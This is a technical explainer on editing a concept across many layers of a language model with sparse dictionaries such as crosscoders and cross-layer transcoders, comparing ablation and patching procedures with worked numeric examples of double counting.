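# Editing a concept across many layers of a language model with one cross-layer feature

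## Features, layers and the dictionaries used to edit them

Concept editing changes a language model's behavior by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, without changing its weights or prompt. A researcher finds the pattern of activation associated with a concept, such as a city or the habit of refusing requests, and then removes it, holds it at a chosen strength or adds more of it. The usual tool for finding these patterns is a sparse dictionary, a second, simpler network trained to reconstruct the model's activations by combining a few components at a time from a large set. These components are called features. Most dictionaries cover a single layer, but the same concept often appears at many layers, so researchers have to find and change a separate feature at each one. Since late 2024, researchers have also trained dictionaries whose features span layers,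 which might make it possible to edit a concept throughout the model by changing one number.

### The residual stream and superposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms what the vector already holds. Write $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ for the attention output, $u_\ell$ for the stream as the MLP finds it and $m_\ell$ for the MLP output. Then

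$$u_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell, \qquad m_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(u_\ell), \qquad h_\ell = u_\ell + m_\ell .$$

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll these steps into one sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

Whatever layer 3 writes to this sum is still there at layer 30 unless a layer in between writes its negative. The equations omit normalisation. Each part rescales the stream to a standard size before reading it, so an old contribution can stay in the sum but have less effect as the total grows.

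Single coordinates of these vectors rarely mean anything by themselves. The working assumption, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space, and that the model fits in many more of these directions than the space has dimensions because they are only nearly perpendicular. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis. Some concepts do not correspond to a single direction at all. Where the hypothesis holds, subtracting one concept's direction also slightly shifts the reading of every other concept whose direction overlaps with it.

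### Dictionaries for a single layer

Every dictionary here has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the directions each feature writes. Let $z_i$ be the activation of feature $i$, $e_i$ its encoder vector and $d_i$ its decoder vector. The offsets $b_i$ and $c$ are learned, and a hat marks a reconstruction. The losses below are for one token position, and training averages them over a large body of text.

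A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds the activations of one layer from themselves:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h_\ell + b_i), \qquad \hat h_\ell = c + \sum_i z_i d_i,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|h_\ell - \hat h_\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \|d_i\| .$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features inactive. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this form of the loss on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It penalizes each feature by the length of the vector that feature adds to the reconstruction. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder vector to match. The paper's largest SAE had about 34 million features, all on the model's middle layer, with fewer than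 300 active on an average token. One of these features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures.

A transcoder has nearly the same form but a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained it to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot u_\ell + b_i), \qquad \hat m_\ell = c + \sum_i z_i d_i,$$

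$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|m_\ell - \hat m_\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

The transcoder's penalty depends only on activation, so it is equivalent to the SAE's when all decoder vectors have unit length. Dunefsky and colleagues looked for a pattern in each of 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE on the same layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which features came from which dictionary. They judged 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's to be interpretable, so the change of target does little harm to interpretability.

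The choice between an SAE and a transcoder changes what an edit removes. An SAE on the residual stream describes everything that has accumulated there by layer $\ell$, while a transcoder describes only what one MLP adds. Deleting a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature from a transcoder at layer 20 therefore leaves in place any information about the bridge that layers 1 to 19 have already added to the residual stream.

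Covering a whole model in this way takes one dictionary per layer, trained separately and used together: a per-layer stack.

### Why one concept appears at many layers

The simplest reason a concept has features at many layers is that it persists in the residual stream. The stream is a sum, so a concept written early stays readable later, and an SAE at each later layer will learn its own feature for it. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) give a hypothetical example in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Two concepts are present at layer $L$, the MLPs at layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into a third, and all three survive to layer $L+4$. Per-layer SAEs would need 13 features to describe this, five for each of the first two concepts and three for the third, while an ideal cross-layer dictionary would need one per concept.

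In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) ran into this duplication when they tried to join single-layer dictionaries into a multi-layer one for Google's Gemma 3 models. They kept selecting features on different layers for roughly the same concept, and had to remove later features whose encoders closely aligned with the decoder of one they had already chosen.

In amplification, later layers actively write a concept again at a larger magnitude. Without this, a concept written only at layer 2 would be relatively weak by layer 20, because in many models the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth and normalisation divides by that norm. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in an 18-layer research model given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Per-layer transcoders showed a path of length seven consisting entirely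 of Copenhagen features, each exciting the next.

Several layers may also compute a concept in parallel. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so two neighbouring layers can act almost like parallel branches, and a model with more layers than a computation has steps can split one step between layers. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. No single layer then holds the whole concept, so a dictionary for one layer captures only part of it.

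These causes call for different edits. If a concept only persists, removing it where it first appears removes it from every later layer. If later layers amplify it, removing it early should also prevent the amplification, provided nothing else triggers it. If several layers compute it in parallel, removing one layer's contribution leaves the others intact. An editor seldom knows beforehand which case applies, and many concepts probably involve some of each.

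### Dictionaries that span layers

Lindsey and colleagues proposed the crosscoder in October 2024 as a way to learn such a concept once. It has a single set of activations, computed from all the layers it covers, and a separate decoder vector for each layer:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} e_i^{\ell} \cdot h_\ell + b_i\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = c^{\ell} + \sum_i z_i d_i^{\ell},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CC}} = \sum_\ell \|h_\ell - \hat h_\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_\ell \|d_i^{\ell}\| .$$

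A crosscoder feature counts as one feature because it is active on the same pieces of text at every layer. Its direction can change from layer to layer. Most decoder directions were far more stable across layers than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong. Changing a crosscoder feature is therefore a different edit from adding one fixed vector at every layer.

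Suppose a feature with activation 1 writes a vector of length 1 to each of ten layers. Its penalty is $10\lambda$, the same as the total for ten separate SAE features that write the same vectors, so the penalty itself does not favour merging them. The incentive to merge comes from the limited size of the dictionary, since one shared feature frees nine places for other concepts. Lindsey and colleagues also considered treating the ten vectors as one long vector, whose length is $\sqrt{10}$. This reduces the penalty to about $3.2\lambda$ and so favours spreading a feature across layers. They kept the original penalty in their experiments, partly because it allows a fair comparison with SAEs and partly because it is better at revealing features that belong to particular layers.

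Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder reached a clearly lower loss, but at large compute budgets it needed roughly twice the training compute to reach the same loss as the SAEs. Its equations do not require a feature to rely on many layers. Most features peaked at one layer and weakened on either side, some abruptly and many gradually. A gradual rise is equally consistent with parallel computation and amplification, and Lindsey and colleagues say that decoder lengths alone cannot distinguish the two.

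This basic version is an acausal crosscoder, meaning that its features read later layers as well as earlier ones. An editor can compute a feature's activation only after the model has run through the last layer the feature reads, so editing the earlier layers requires an unedited run first. A weakly causal crosscoder avoids this by giving each feature an encoder at one layer and decoders for that layer and later ones. However, in Lindsey and colleagues' experiments, this design needed three to four times as many features to perform as well as the acausal one.

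Terminology and training methods vary between papers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses "causal" only for crosscoders that predict later layers from earlier ones. *fmxcoders* (2026) trains crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle-layer positions in the stream and enforces sparsity by keeping only the largest activations in each batch. Crosscoders can also span two models instead of two layers, as in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026).

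A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) carries the same idea over to MLP outputs. Lindsey and colleagues had tried early versions, and in March 2025 Ameisen and colleagues made it the basis of a method for tracing a model's computation step by step. Each feature reads the stream at one layer, $k$, and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$z_i^{k} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(e_i^{k} \cdot u_k), \qquad \hat m_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \sum_i z_i^{k} d_i^{k\to\ell},$$

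$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLT}} = \sum_\ell \|m_\ell - \hat m_\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k \sum_i \tanh\!\Big(\gamma\, z_i^{k} \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{\ell \ge k} \|d_i^{k\to\ell}\|^2}\Big).$$

JumpReLU is a ReLU that outputs zero until its input passes a learned threshold. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how steeply the penalty rises. Keeping only the decoders with $\ell = k$ turns the CLT into a stack of per-layer transcoders (PLTs). Ameisen and colleagues compared the CLT against this baseline.

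The CLT penalty favours, in two ways, merging a chain of repeated features into one. It measures all of a feature's decoder vectors as one long vector, and its tanh levels off at 1, so an active feature adds at most $\lambda$ to the penalty however many layers it writes to. Ten strongly active features at ten layers could add close to $10\lambda$. This merging happened with Copenhagen, where features at layer 1 replaced the whole chain. In the graphs for one capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

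Combining features across layers can also hide how they interact. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The CLT's graph doesn't show this loop. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the loop exists in the original model, the CLT misdescribes how the model works, even though it predicts the activations well. A decoder shows how much of a concept each layer adds, but not whether layer 6 added its part because of what layer 5 had written. An edit that subtracts the feature's vector at every layer in turn can therefore count the concept's effect more than once.

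CLTs also take a lot of compute to train. The parameter formula in Barez and colleagues implies that, for a model with $L$ layers, a CLT has $(L+3)/4$ times as many parameters as a per-layer stack with the same number of features. That is about five times as many for 18 layers and sixteen for 60. Ameisen and colleagues argue that a CLT needs fewer features for the same quality, so with equal training compute it performs about as well as the per-layer stack or somewhat better. The compute required still limits which CLTs are available to outside researchers. The suite that Google DeepMind (2025) released that December has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of every Gemma 3 model up to 27 billion parameters. According to McDougall and colleagues, it has crosscoders for only four layers of each model, and CLTs only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

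### Ablating, clamping and steering

With a single-layer SAE the edit itself is short. The model's activation equals the dictionary's reconstruction plus whatever the dictionary missed, $\varepsilon_\ell$:

$$h_\ell = c + \sum_i z_i d_i + \varepsilon_\ell .$$

To ablate feature $j$ is to set its contribution to zero, to clamp it is to fix its activation at a chosen value $v$, and to steer is to add some multiple $\alpha$ of its direction regardless of how active it was:

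$$\text{ablate: } h_\ell - z_j d_j, \qquad \text{clamp: } h_\ell + (v - z_j)\, d_j, \qquad \text{steer: } h_\ell + \alpha d_j .$$

Ablation is clamping with $v = 0$. It does nothing on a token where the feature is inactive, whereas steering acts everywhere the editor applies it. After the edit, the layers after $\ell$ run as usual on the altered vector.

None of these edits include the error term $\varepsilon_\ell$, because they all start from the model's true activation. An edit that started from the reconstruction instead and dropped feature $j$ would delete the error along with the concept, and the error is large. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was left unexplained. McDougall and colleagues replace a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.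 They find that SAEs on the residual stream consistently worsen prediction more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs.

The same problem is worse for multi-layer dictionaries, because errors at one layer feed into the next. Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model by substituting CLT reconstructions for the output of every MLP. With their largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test was hard because they had chosen prompts that the original model predicted correctly but without high confidence. To study a single prompt closely, they add each layer's error back as a constant and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors, which makes the match exact. Without these adjustments, someone who removed a concept from the replacement model could hardly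 tell which changes came from the edit and which from the substitution.

Leaving the error in place also has a drawback. If the dictionary captured only part of a concept, ablation does not remove the rest, which remains in $\varepsilon_\ell$ or in features that were not edited. This may be one reason why Ameisen and colleagues often found that setting features to zero had too little effect. To change the output noticeably, they had to clamp features to negative multiples of their original values. That is a stronger intervention than removal, and it can put the model into states it never reaches on its own.

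### When an edit works, and when it is faithful and clean

An edit works if the target behaviour changes as intended. For example, ablating a Copenhagen feature while the model completes the capital-city analogy works if the model no longer answers "Denmark". Barez and colleagues include this test among their criteria for a feature. They call it necessity, meaning that ablating the feature removes the concept from the model's responses, and pair it with sufficiency, meaning that activating the feature alone produces the behaviour. A feature can fail the necessity test simply because other features carry the same concept. Single-layer edits should often fail for this reason when a concept is spread over many layers.

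An edit can change a model's answer without being faithful, since a large enough push in almost any direction will stop the model from saying "Denmark". A faithful edit has the same effects as removing or changing the concept itself in the original model. In the example, the edited model should behave much as it would if the prompt had never mentioned Copenhagen, in its intermediate steps as well as in its answer. Checking this requires a standard that does not come from the dictionary, such as a run on an altered prompt or a circuit whose workings are already known. Ameisen and colleagues use the related term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the extent to which a change made inside the replacement model has the same downstream effects as the corresponding change in the original. They point out that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee this, because even a CLT with zero error on its training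 data could have learned a different function from the model's and would then go wrong on inputs unlike that data, which may well include edited activations.

A clean edit changes the target behaviour and leaves unrelated behaviour alone. For example, the model should still name the capital of Norway correctly and write grammatical English. Barez and colleagues' third criterion, specificity, is similar, since it requires a feature's causal effect to match its concept and nothing else. Templeton and colleagues instead use "specificity" to mean that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. A feature can pass their test and still change unrelated behaviour when edited, because the test covers only what activates the feature, and the side effects come from what its decoder writes.

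How clean an edit is depends on what counts as unrelated to the concept. Removing Copenhagen should damage answers about the Danish parliament, and an edit that left them intact would be suspect. Cleanliness also depends on the edit's strength, since an edit that changes nothing has no side effects. A cross-layer edit that disturbs less than a stack of per-layer edits may have removed less of the concept, so comparing their side effects means little unless both change the target behaviour by the same amount.

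## What the algebra says about editing one feature at many layers

Ablating a feature of a single-layer SAE takes one subtraction, $h_\ell - z_j d_j$. A cross-layer feature has one activation but a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to, so an editor who sets that activation to zero must also choose which layers to edit and whether the computation between them may change in response. Researchers have tried at least five procedures. These differ in how much computation they need, and on the same feature they can leave anything from most of the concept to a large negative amount of it.

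### Subtracting at one layer

Single-site ablation treats the dictionary as if it covered only one layer, $s$. For a crosscoder on the residual stream, and for a CLT feature that reads at layer $k$, the edits are

$$h'_s = h_s - \beta z_j d_j^{s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad m'_s = m_s - \beta z_j^{k} d_j^{k\to s},$$

where a prime marks an edited value. Setting $\beta = 1$ removes exactly what the dictionary attributes to the feature at that layer, and larger values overshoot.

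With a CLT, this edit needs only one forward pass, because the model reaches layer $k$, where the feature reads, before it computes any of the MLP outputs the feature writes to. Editing those outputs cannot change the feature's activation, because the input to layer $k$ at every token position depends only on earlier layers.

An acausal crosscoder needs an unedited run first, because its features usually depend on layers after $s$ as well. After computing $z_j$, the editor reruns the model from layer $s$ with the edit applied. During text generation, every new token requires both runs and is chosen from the output of the edited one.

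An edit changes the activations in later layers, so encoding the edited run gives a new value for the feature, which is not necessarily zero. For example, if the editor changes only the last layer that the crosscoder covers, all the earlier layers still contribute their original terms to the encoder's sum, so the feature will probably still be active when the crosscoder encodes the edited run.

With a CLT, a single-site edit can miss much of the feature's influence. Ameisen and colleagues give a formula for the direct connection, through the residual stream, from feature $j$ to a feature $t$ that reads at a later layer $\ell_t$:

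$$V_{jt} = e_t \cdot \sum_{\ell=k}^{\ell_t - 1} d_j^{k\to\ell}.$$

Editing one layer removes only one term of this sum, but the editor can try to compensate with a larger scale. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) sums the decoder vectors of a group of features, adds a multiple of the total to the residual stream at one layer, and tries a range of multiples to find the most effective one. The best multiple depends on both how strongly the concept was present and how much of it the single-layer edit missed, and trying different multiples does not separate the two.

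### Subtracting at every layer

All-site ablation subtracts a scaled term at every layer as the model runs. If $F_s$ is the model's own computation from one crosscoder site to the next, the edits for a crosscoder and for a CLT are

$$h'_s = F_s(h'_{s-1}) - \alpha z_j d_j^{s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad m'_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(u'_\ell) - \alpha z_j^{k} d_j^{k\to\ell}.$$

Even with $\alpha = 1$, which looks like the natural way to ablate the feature, this edit can subtract too much, because each layer runs on a stream from which earlier edits have already removed some of the concept. If layer 5 wrote the concept only because it read it from layer 4, removing it at layer 4 stops layer 5 from writing it, and the edit at layer 5 then subtracts a contribution that is no longer there. Ameisen and colleagues call this double-counting and warn that it could compound over many layers.

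A two-layer model with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Layer 1 writes 1 unit of a concept. Layer 2 copies half of what it reads, so it writes 0.5 and the total is 1.5. A CLT can represent both writes with one feature that reads at layer 1, has activation 1, and has decoders of 1 for layer 1 and 0.5 for layer 2. Subtracting both decoders during the forward pass reduces layer 1's output from 1 to 0, so layer 2 reads 0 and writes 0. The edit then subtracts 0.5 from layer 2's output, and the stream ends at −0.5.

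Suppose layer 2 instead computes its 0.5 without reading what layer 1 wrote. If the two contributions always occur together, the activations and decoders are the same as before, but the same edit now leaves exactly 0. Editing layer 1 alone, which was enough when layer 2 copied layer 1, leaves 0.5.

| Edit | Concept left if layer 2 copies | Concept left if layer 2 computes independently |
|---|---|---|
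| None | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Subtract 1 at layer 1 only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Subtract 0.5 at layer 2 only | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract both during the forward pass | −0.5 | 0 |
| Constrained patching over both layers | 0 | 0 |

Constrained patching, in the last row, subtracts each decoder from an MLP output saved during an unedited run. It therefore computes $1 - 1$ and $0.5 - 0.5$ regardless of how layer 2 works.

An editor cannot tell from the CLT which column applies, because its decoders are the same in both. Lindsey and colleagues saw a related risk when they proposed attributing a feature's effect at a late layer directly to its activity at an early one. This shortens the description of a computation, but they expected the resulting causal account to differ from the model's actual mechanism.

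Rescaling the edit does not solve the problem. At scale $\alpha$, all-site ablation leaves $1.5 - 2\alpha$ if layer 2 copies, which is zero at $\alpha = 0.75$, and $1.5 - 1.5\alpha$ if it does not, which is zero at $\alpha = 1$. Even at $\alpha = 0.75$, the copying model reaches zero only because layer 2's edited output of −0.25 cancels the 0.25 that layer 1 still writes. Layer 2 reads that 0.25, so anything else it does with the concept still happens, at a quarter of its original strength.

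Many real layers probably copy part of what they write from earlier layers and compute the rest independently. If layer 2 copies a share $q$ of its 0.5 from layer 1, subtracting both decoders leaves $-0.5q$, and editing only layer 1 leaves $0.5(1-q)$.

### Residual-stream crosscoders and longer chains

The error can grow much larger in a crosscoder that covers $L$ sites in the residual stream. As a second illustration, suppose that the model is linear, that the concept keeps the same direction throughout, and that every site holds 1 unit of it. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of a change at one site that survives to the next, and $r_s$ the amount of the concept missing at site $s$ after the edit. If the editor subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ at each site, then

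$$r_s = \rho\, r_{s-1} + \alpha, \quad r_0 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_L = \alpha\,(1 + \rho + \dots + \rho^{L-1}).$$

If every layer carries the edit forward, $\rho = 1$ and a fraction $1 - L\alpha$ of the concept remains at the last site. If each layer rewrites the concept regardless of its input, $\rho = 0$ and the fraction remaining there is $1 - \alpha$.

With 18 sites, subtracting the full amount at every site leaves −17 units in the first case and none in the second. Dividing the edit evenly, with $\alpha = 1/18$, leaves none in the first case and about 94% in the second. If half of each change survives, the right scale is about 0.5. The obvious defaults of $1$ and $1/L$ are each correct at one extreme. The decoder does not show where between them a given concept lies.

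An edit can produce the right value at the last site and still be unfaithful. When $\rho = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/L$, site $s$ still holds $1 - s/L$ of the concept, so a layer halfway through the model receives half of it. If that layer derives Denmark from Copenhagen, it may do so before the edit has fully removed Copenhagen. Subtracting the whole unit at the first site would prevent this, provided that later layers only carry the concept forward.

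Residual-stream crosscoders are more prone to double counting than CLTs. A CLT decoder represents what one MLP adds, while a crosscoder decoder represents everything accumulated by that site. For the two-layer model above, a crosscoder's decoders would be 1 and 1.5. Subtracting both in full leaves the concept at −1.5 if layer 2 copies, and still at −1 if layer 2 computes its part independently. The residual connection passes every change on by default, so $\rho$ is zero only if a layer erases what arrives and writes the concept again from another source.

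Researchers only partly know how much real models carry forward. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) fitted affine maps, each a matrix plus an offset, from the activations of one layer to those of a later one. The maps explained a large fraction of the variance in Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B, though in Gemma they explained less as the distance between layers grew. This does not establish that $\rho$ is close to 1, because maps fitted to unedited activations cannot distinguish copying from independent computation. If two layers compute the same thing from the same source, the activations of one also predict those of the other well.

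Poduval and colleagues also replaced the activations at four layers of Pythia at once with SAE reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The damage was far smaller than the sum of the damage from replacing each layer alone, especially when the SAEs could use only a few features at a time, so edits at separate layers evidently interact. Removing a single concept could behave differently, though, because these replacements discard everything the SAEs fail to reconstruct.

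An affine map also suggests a way to correct all-site ablation. If the matrix $A$ predicts how a change at one site will appear at the next, the editor can subtract only what the earlier edit has not already removed, $z_j(d_j^{s+1} - A\, d_j^{s})$. But if the two layers compute the concept independently, $A$ overstates how much of the earlier edit reaches the later layer, and the editor subtracts too little.

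Lindsey and colleagues take the drift of a feature's decoder direction from layer to layer as a sign that the residual connection does not simply relay features unchanged. They also trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP and on that MLP's output. Features present in both places had directions that were only weakly correlated, and the MLP seemed to pass many of them on along a different direction. Double counting is still possible, because if the MLP writes the new direction in response to the old one, removing the old direction before the MLP removes both.

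Some steering methods address the opposite concern, that later layers will undo an edit. For this reason, *CircuitSteer* (2026) adds a vector at each of several successive layers. Each vector is the average of the decoder directions of selected SAE features at that layer. Repeating the edit makes sense if $\rho$ is well below 1, but if $\rho$ is close to 1, the added vectors accumulate.

### Constrained patching

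Ameisen and colleagues avoid double counting by preventing the MLPs inside the edited range from responding to the edit. They run the unedited model once and store its MLP outputs. For a feature that reads at layer $k$, they compute edited outputs in advance up to a chosen last layer $e$, and let the later layers run freely:

$$m'_\ell = m_\ell + (M-1)\, z_j^{k} d_j^{k\to\ell} \quad (k \le \ell \le e), \qquad m'_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(u'_\ell) \quad (\ell > e).$$

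The factor $M$ multiplies the feature's activation, so $M = 0$ ablates the feature and $M = -1$ reverses its sign.

The method requires a last layer because fixing every MLP output would leave no MLP free to respond, and we would learn little from the run about what the model does without the concept. If the range ends too early, the edit misses what the feature writes to later layers. In the two-layer example, setting $e = 1$ turns constrained patching into an edit at layer 1 alone, which leaves 0.5 if layer 2 computes independently.

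Within the edited range of layers, the method also suppresses knock-on effects. Suppose layer 2 reads Copenhagen and writes Denmark, and the CLT has a separate feature for Denmark. If the editor ablates the Copenhagen feature over layers 1 and 2, the model uses layer 2's stored output minus the Copenhagen feature's contribution. Layer 3 therefore receives Denmark without Copenhagen. A model that had never read the word "Copenhagen" would not be in this state, so the edit is not faithful even though it removes exactly the right amount of Copenhagen.

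Ameisen and colleagues describe how this affects an edit of the 18-layer model on the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Features for the word "Analytics" influence the answer mostly through intermediate features at layer 13 and beyond, which promote acronyms containing the right letters. If an editor suppresses the "Analytics" features and extends the range by moving $e$ later, the effect on the answer should level off before layer 13 and then shrink, because a range that includes the intermediate features also stops them from changing. A longer range can therefore have a smaller effect, even though it covers more of what a feature writes.

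There is no standard rule for choosing the last layer. For their acronym edits, Ameisen and colleagues chose the layer that suppressed the answer most. This makes an edit look stronger than it would with a range fixed in advance. For a more systematic measurement, they fixed the range at the feature's own layer and the next two, a choice they call arbitrary. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) edit layers 16 to 21 of Gemma 2 2B when they replace Texas with California in a question about state capitals. They chose a range late enough for all the edited features to have an effect.

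A successful constrained edit also confirms little, because the researcher has already computed its direct effect from the dictionary's weights. With attention patterns and normalisation held fixed, the edit changes the input to a later feature $t$ by $(M-1)\, z_j V_{jt}$, plus a similar term for what attention carries, as long as the range covers every layer in the sum. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct effects like this are nearly certain to appear. If feature A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will reduce B almost by construction, so the real test is whether C also falls.

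For a crosscoder on the residual stream, constrained patching up to layer $e$ reduces to single-site ablation at $e$. Everything after layer $e$ depends only on the residual stream at $e$, across all token positions, so fixing a series of edited residual vectors up to $e$ has the same result as fixing only the last one.

### Iterative patching

Iterative patching allows knock-on effects inside the range by recomputing the features there. After changing feature $j$, the editor encodes the edited stream at the next layer, decodes the new activations and continues in this way to the end of the range. If the reconstruction error stays at its value from the unedited run, the edited MLP output is

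$$m'_\ell = m_\ell + \sum_{k \le \ell} \sum_i \big(z_i^{k\prime} - z_i^{k}\big)\, d_i^{k\to\ell}, \qquad z_i^{k\prime} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(e_i^{k} \cdot u'_k),$$

with the activation of feature $j$ itself held at the chosen value. In the Copenhagen example, the Denmark feature now receives no input from Copenhagen and switches off. The edit also avoids double counting, because the model's own MLPs do not run inside the range.

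This also means the knock-on effects are the dictionary's predictions. If the CLT has merged a chain of mutually reinforcing features into one, iterative patching cannot reproduce the reinforcement. Repeated encoding and decoding also adds errors, which Ameisen and colleagues warn can cascade. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, report a similar build-up when they edit feature activations at every layer and pass the decoded result on.

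Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking individual links between features because it excludes indirect effects from the measurement. Hanna and colleagues' software library uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option. Iterative patching is in principle better suited to removing a concept, because a faithful edit should include the concept's consequences. In practice, its advantage depends on how accurately the dictionary predicts those consequences.

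### Searching for a change that silences the encoder

Perturbation ablation uses the encoder instead of the decoder. It searches for a small change $P_s$ at each crosscoder site, such that the feature no longer fires when the crosscoder encodes the edited run:

$$h'_s = F_s(h'_{s-1}) - P_s, \qquad \mathcal{L}(P) = z_j(h'_1, \dots, h'_L)^2 .$$

The search starts with every $P_s$ at zero and reduces the loss by gradient descent, for a fixed number of steps or until the feature is inactive. The loss doesn't penalize large changes, so they tend to stay small only because the search starts at zero and stops early. To clamp the feature at another value, the editor changes the target and uses the encoder's output before the JumpReLU, since an inactive feature provides no gradient.

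The search avoids subtracting the same contribution twice because it measures the feature after the edits have propagated through the whole model. The gradient for an early site includes the effects that a change there has on later layers. So if layers carry changes forward, early sites receive larger edits than late ones.

But the concept can remain at individual sites even when the encoder is silent. For example, the linear crosscoder with two sites and $\rho = 1$ could have an encoder that averages the two sites and fires when the average is positive. Gradient descent with small steps then approaches $P_1 = 0.8$ and $P_2 = 0.4$. This leaves 0.2 units of the concept at the first site and −0.2 at the second, so the feature is silent because the average is zero, even though both sites still have a nonzero amount of the concept. With more sites, the value at the last one approaches −0.5. If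 each layer instead rewrites the concept afresh, the search removes exactly 1 unit at every site.

The search may also find an adversarial change that exploits quirks of the encoder. The model's later layers read the stream through their own weights, so they may still recover a concept that the encoder no longer detects. Decoder-based edits, by contrast, subtract the feature's contribution according to the dictionary but don't check whether the feature is still active afterwards.

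The procedures compare as follows, where $T$ is the number of gradient steps.

| Procedure | Model runs | Settings to tune | Dictionary weights used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-site ablation | One for a CLT; one plus a partial rerun for an acausal crosscoder | Layer, scale $\beta$ | Encoder for the amount, one decoder vector for the direction |
| All-site ablation | One for a CLT; two for an acausal crosscoder | Scale $\alpha$ | Encoder for the amount, all the feature's decoder vectors |
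| Constrained patching | One unedited run, then one for each last layer tried | Range of layers, multiplier $M$ | Encoder for the amount, decoder vectors within the range |
| Iterative patching | Two, with encoding and decoding throughout the range | Range of layers, chosen activation | Encoders and decoders of all features involved |
| Perturbation ablation | $T$ forward and backward runs and a final forward run, repeated for each token | Learning rate, number of steps | Encoder only |

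### What frozen attention patterns leave out

CLTs describe only what MLPs compute, so anyone editing with one has to handle attention separately. An attention head's pattern determines how much each token position draws from the others. Lindsey and colleagues suggested treating attention as linear by taking its pattern from the prompt being studied. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the patterns this way both in their replacement model and when they edit the original model. A head with a frozen pattern still moves edited content between positions, but the edit cannot change the pattern.

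The size of the omission follows from how heads compute their patterns. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that a head gives to position $p$ when it looks from position $q$. In a standard attention layer this score is $x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_p$, where $x$ is the residual stream as the head reads it and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix belonging to the head. Subtracting $z_j d_j$ at position $p$ changes the score by

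$$-z_j\, x_q^\top W_{QK}\, d_j .$$

Freezing the attention pattern discards this change. If the editor subtracts the concept at both positions, the attention score also gains a term that depends on both activations, so the effects of edits at different tokens do not simply add up.

Some behaviours depend mainly on how an edit changes attention patterns, and freezing the patterns discards that change. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". On the token "Sally", they found features representing the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed these features only from the calculation of attention patterns in selected heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

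Freezing attention patterns can also make an edit look stronger than it is. Kamath and colleagues had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to produce this result, but fewer than half as many when they froze the patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a head in a later layer compensates by attending to it, though they have not studied this in detail. If researchers set an edit's strength with patterns frozen, the edit may be too weak in ordinary use, where all the heads can respond.

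## Editing the same concept with a stack of per-layer dictionaries

A stack of per-layer SAEs has no feature shared across layers. To remove Copenhagen from a 26-layer model, an editor has to find which of the thousands of features at each layer represents Copenhagen, then edit up to 26 of them in a single run. But each layer has its own encoder, so the editor can measure how much of the concept remains at a layer before subtracting anything there.

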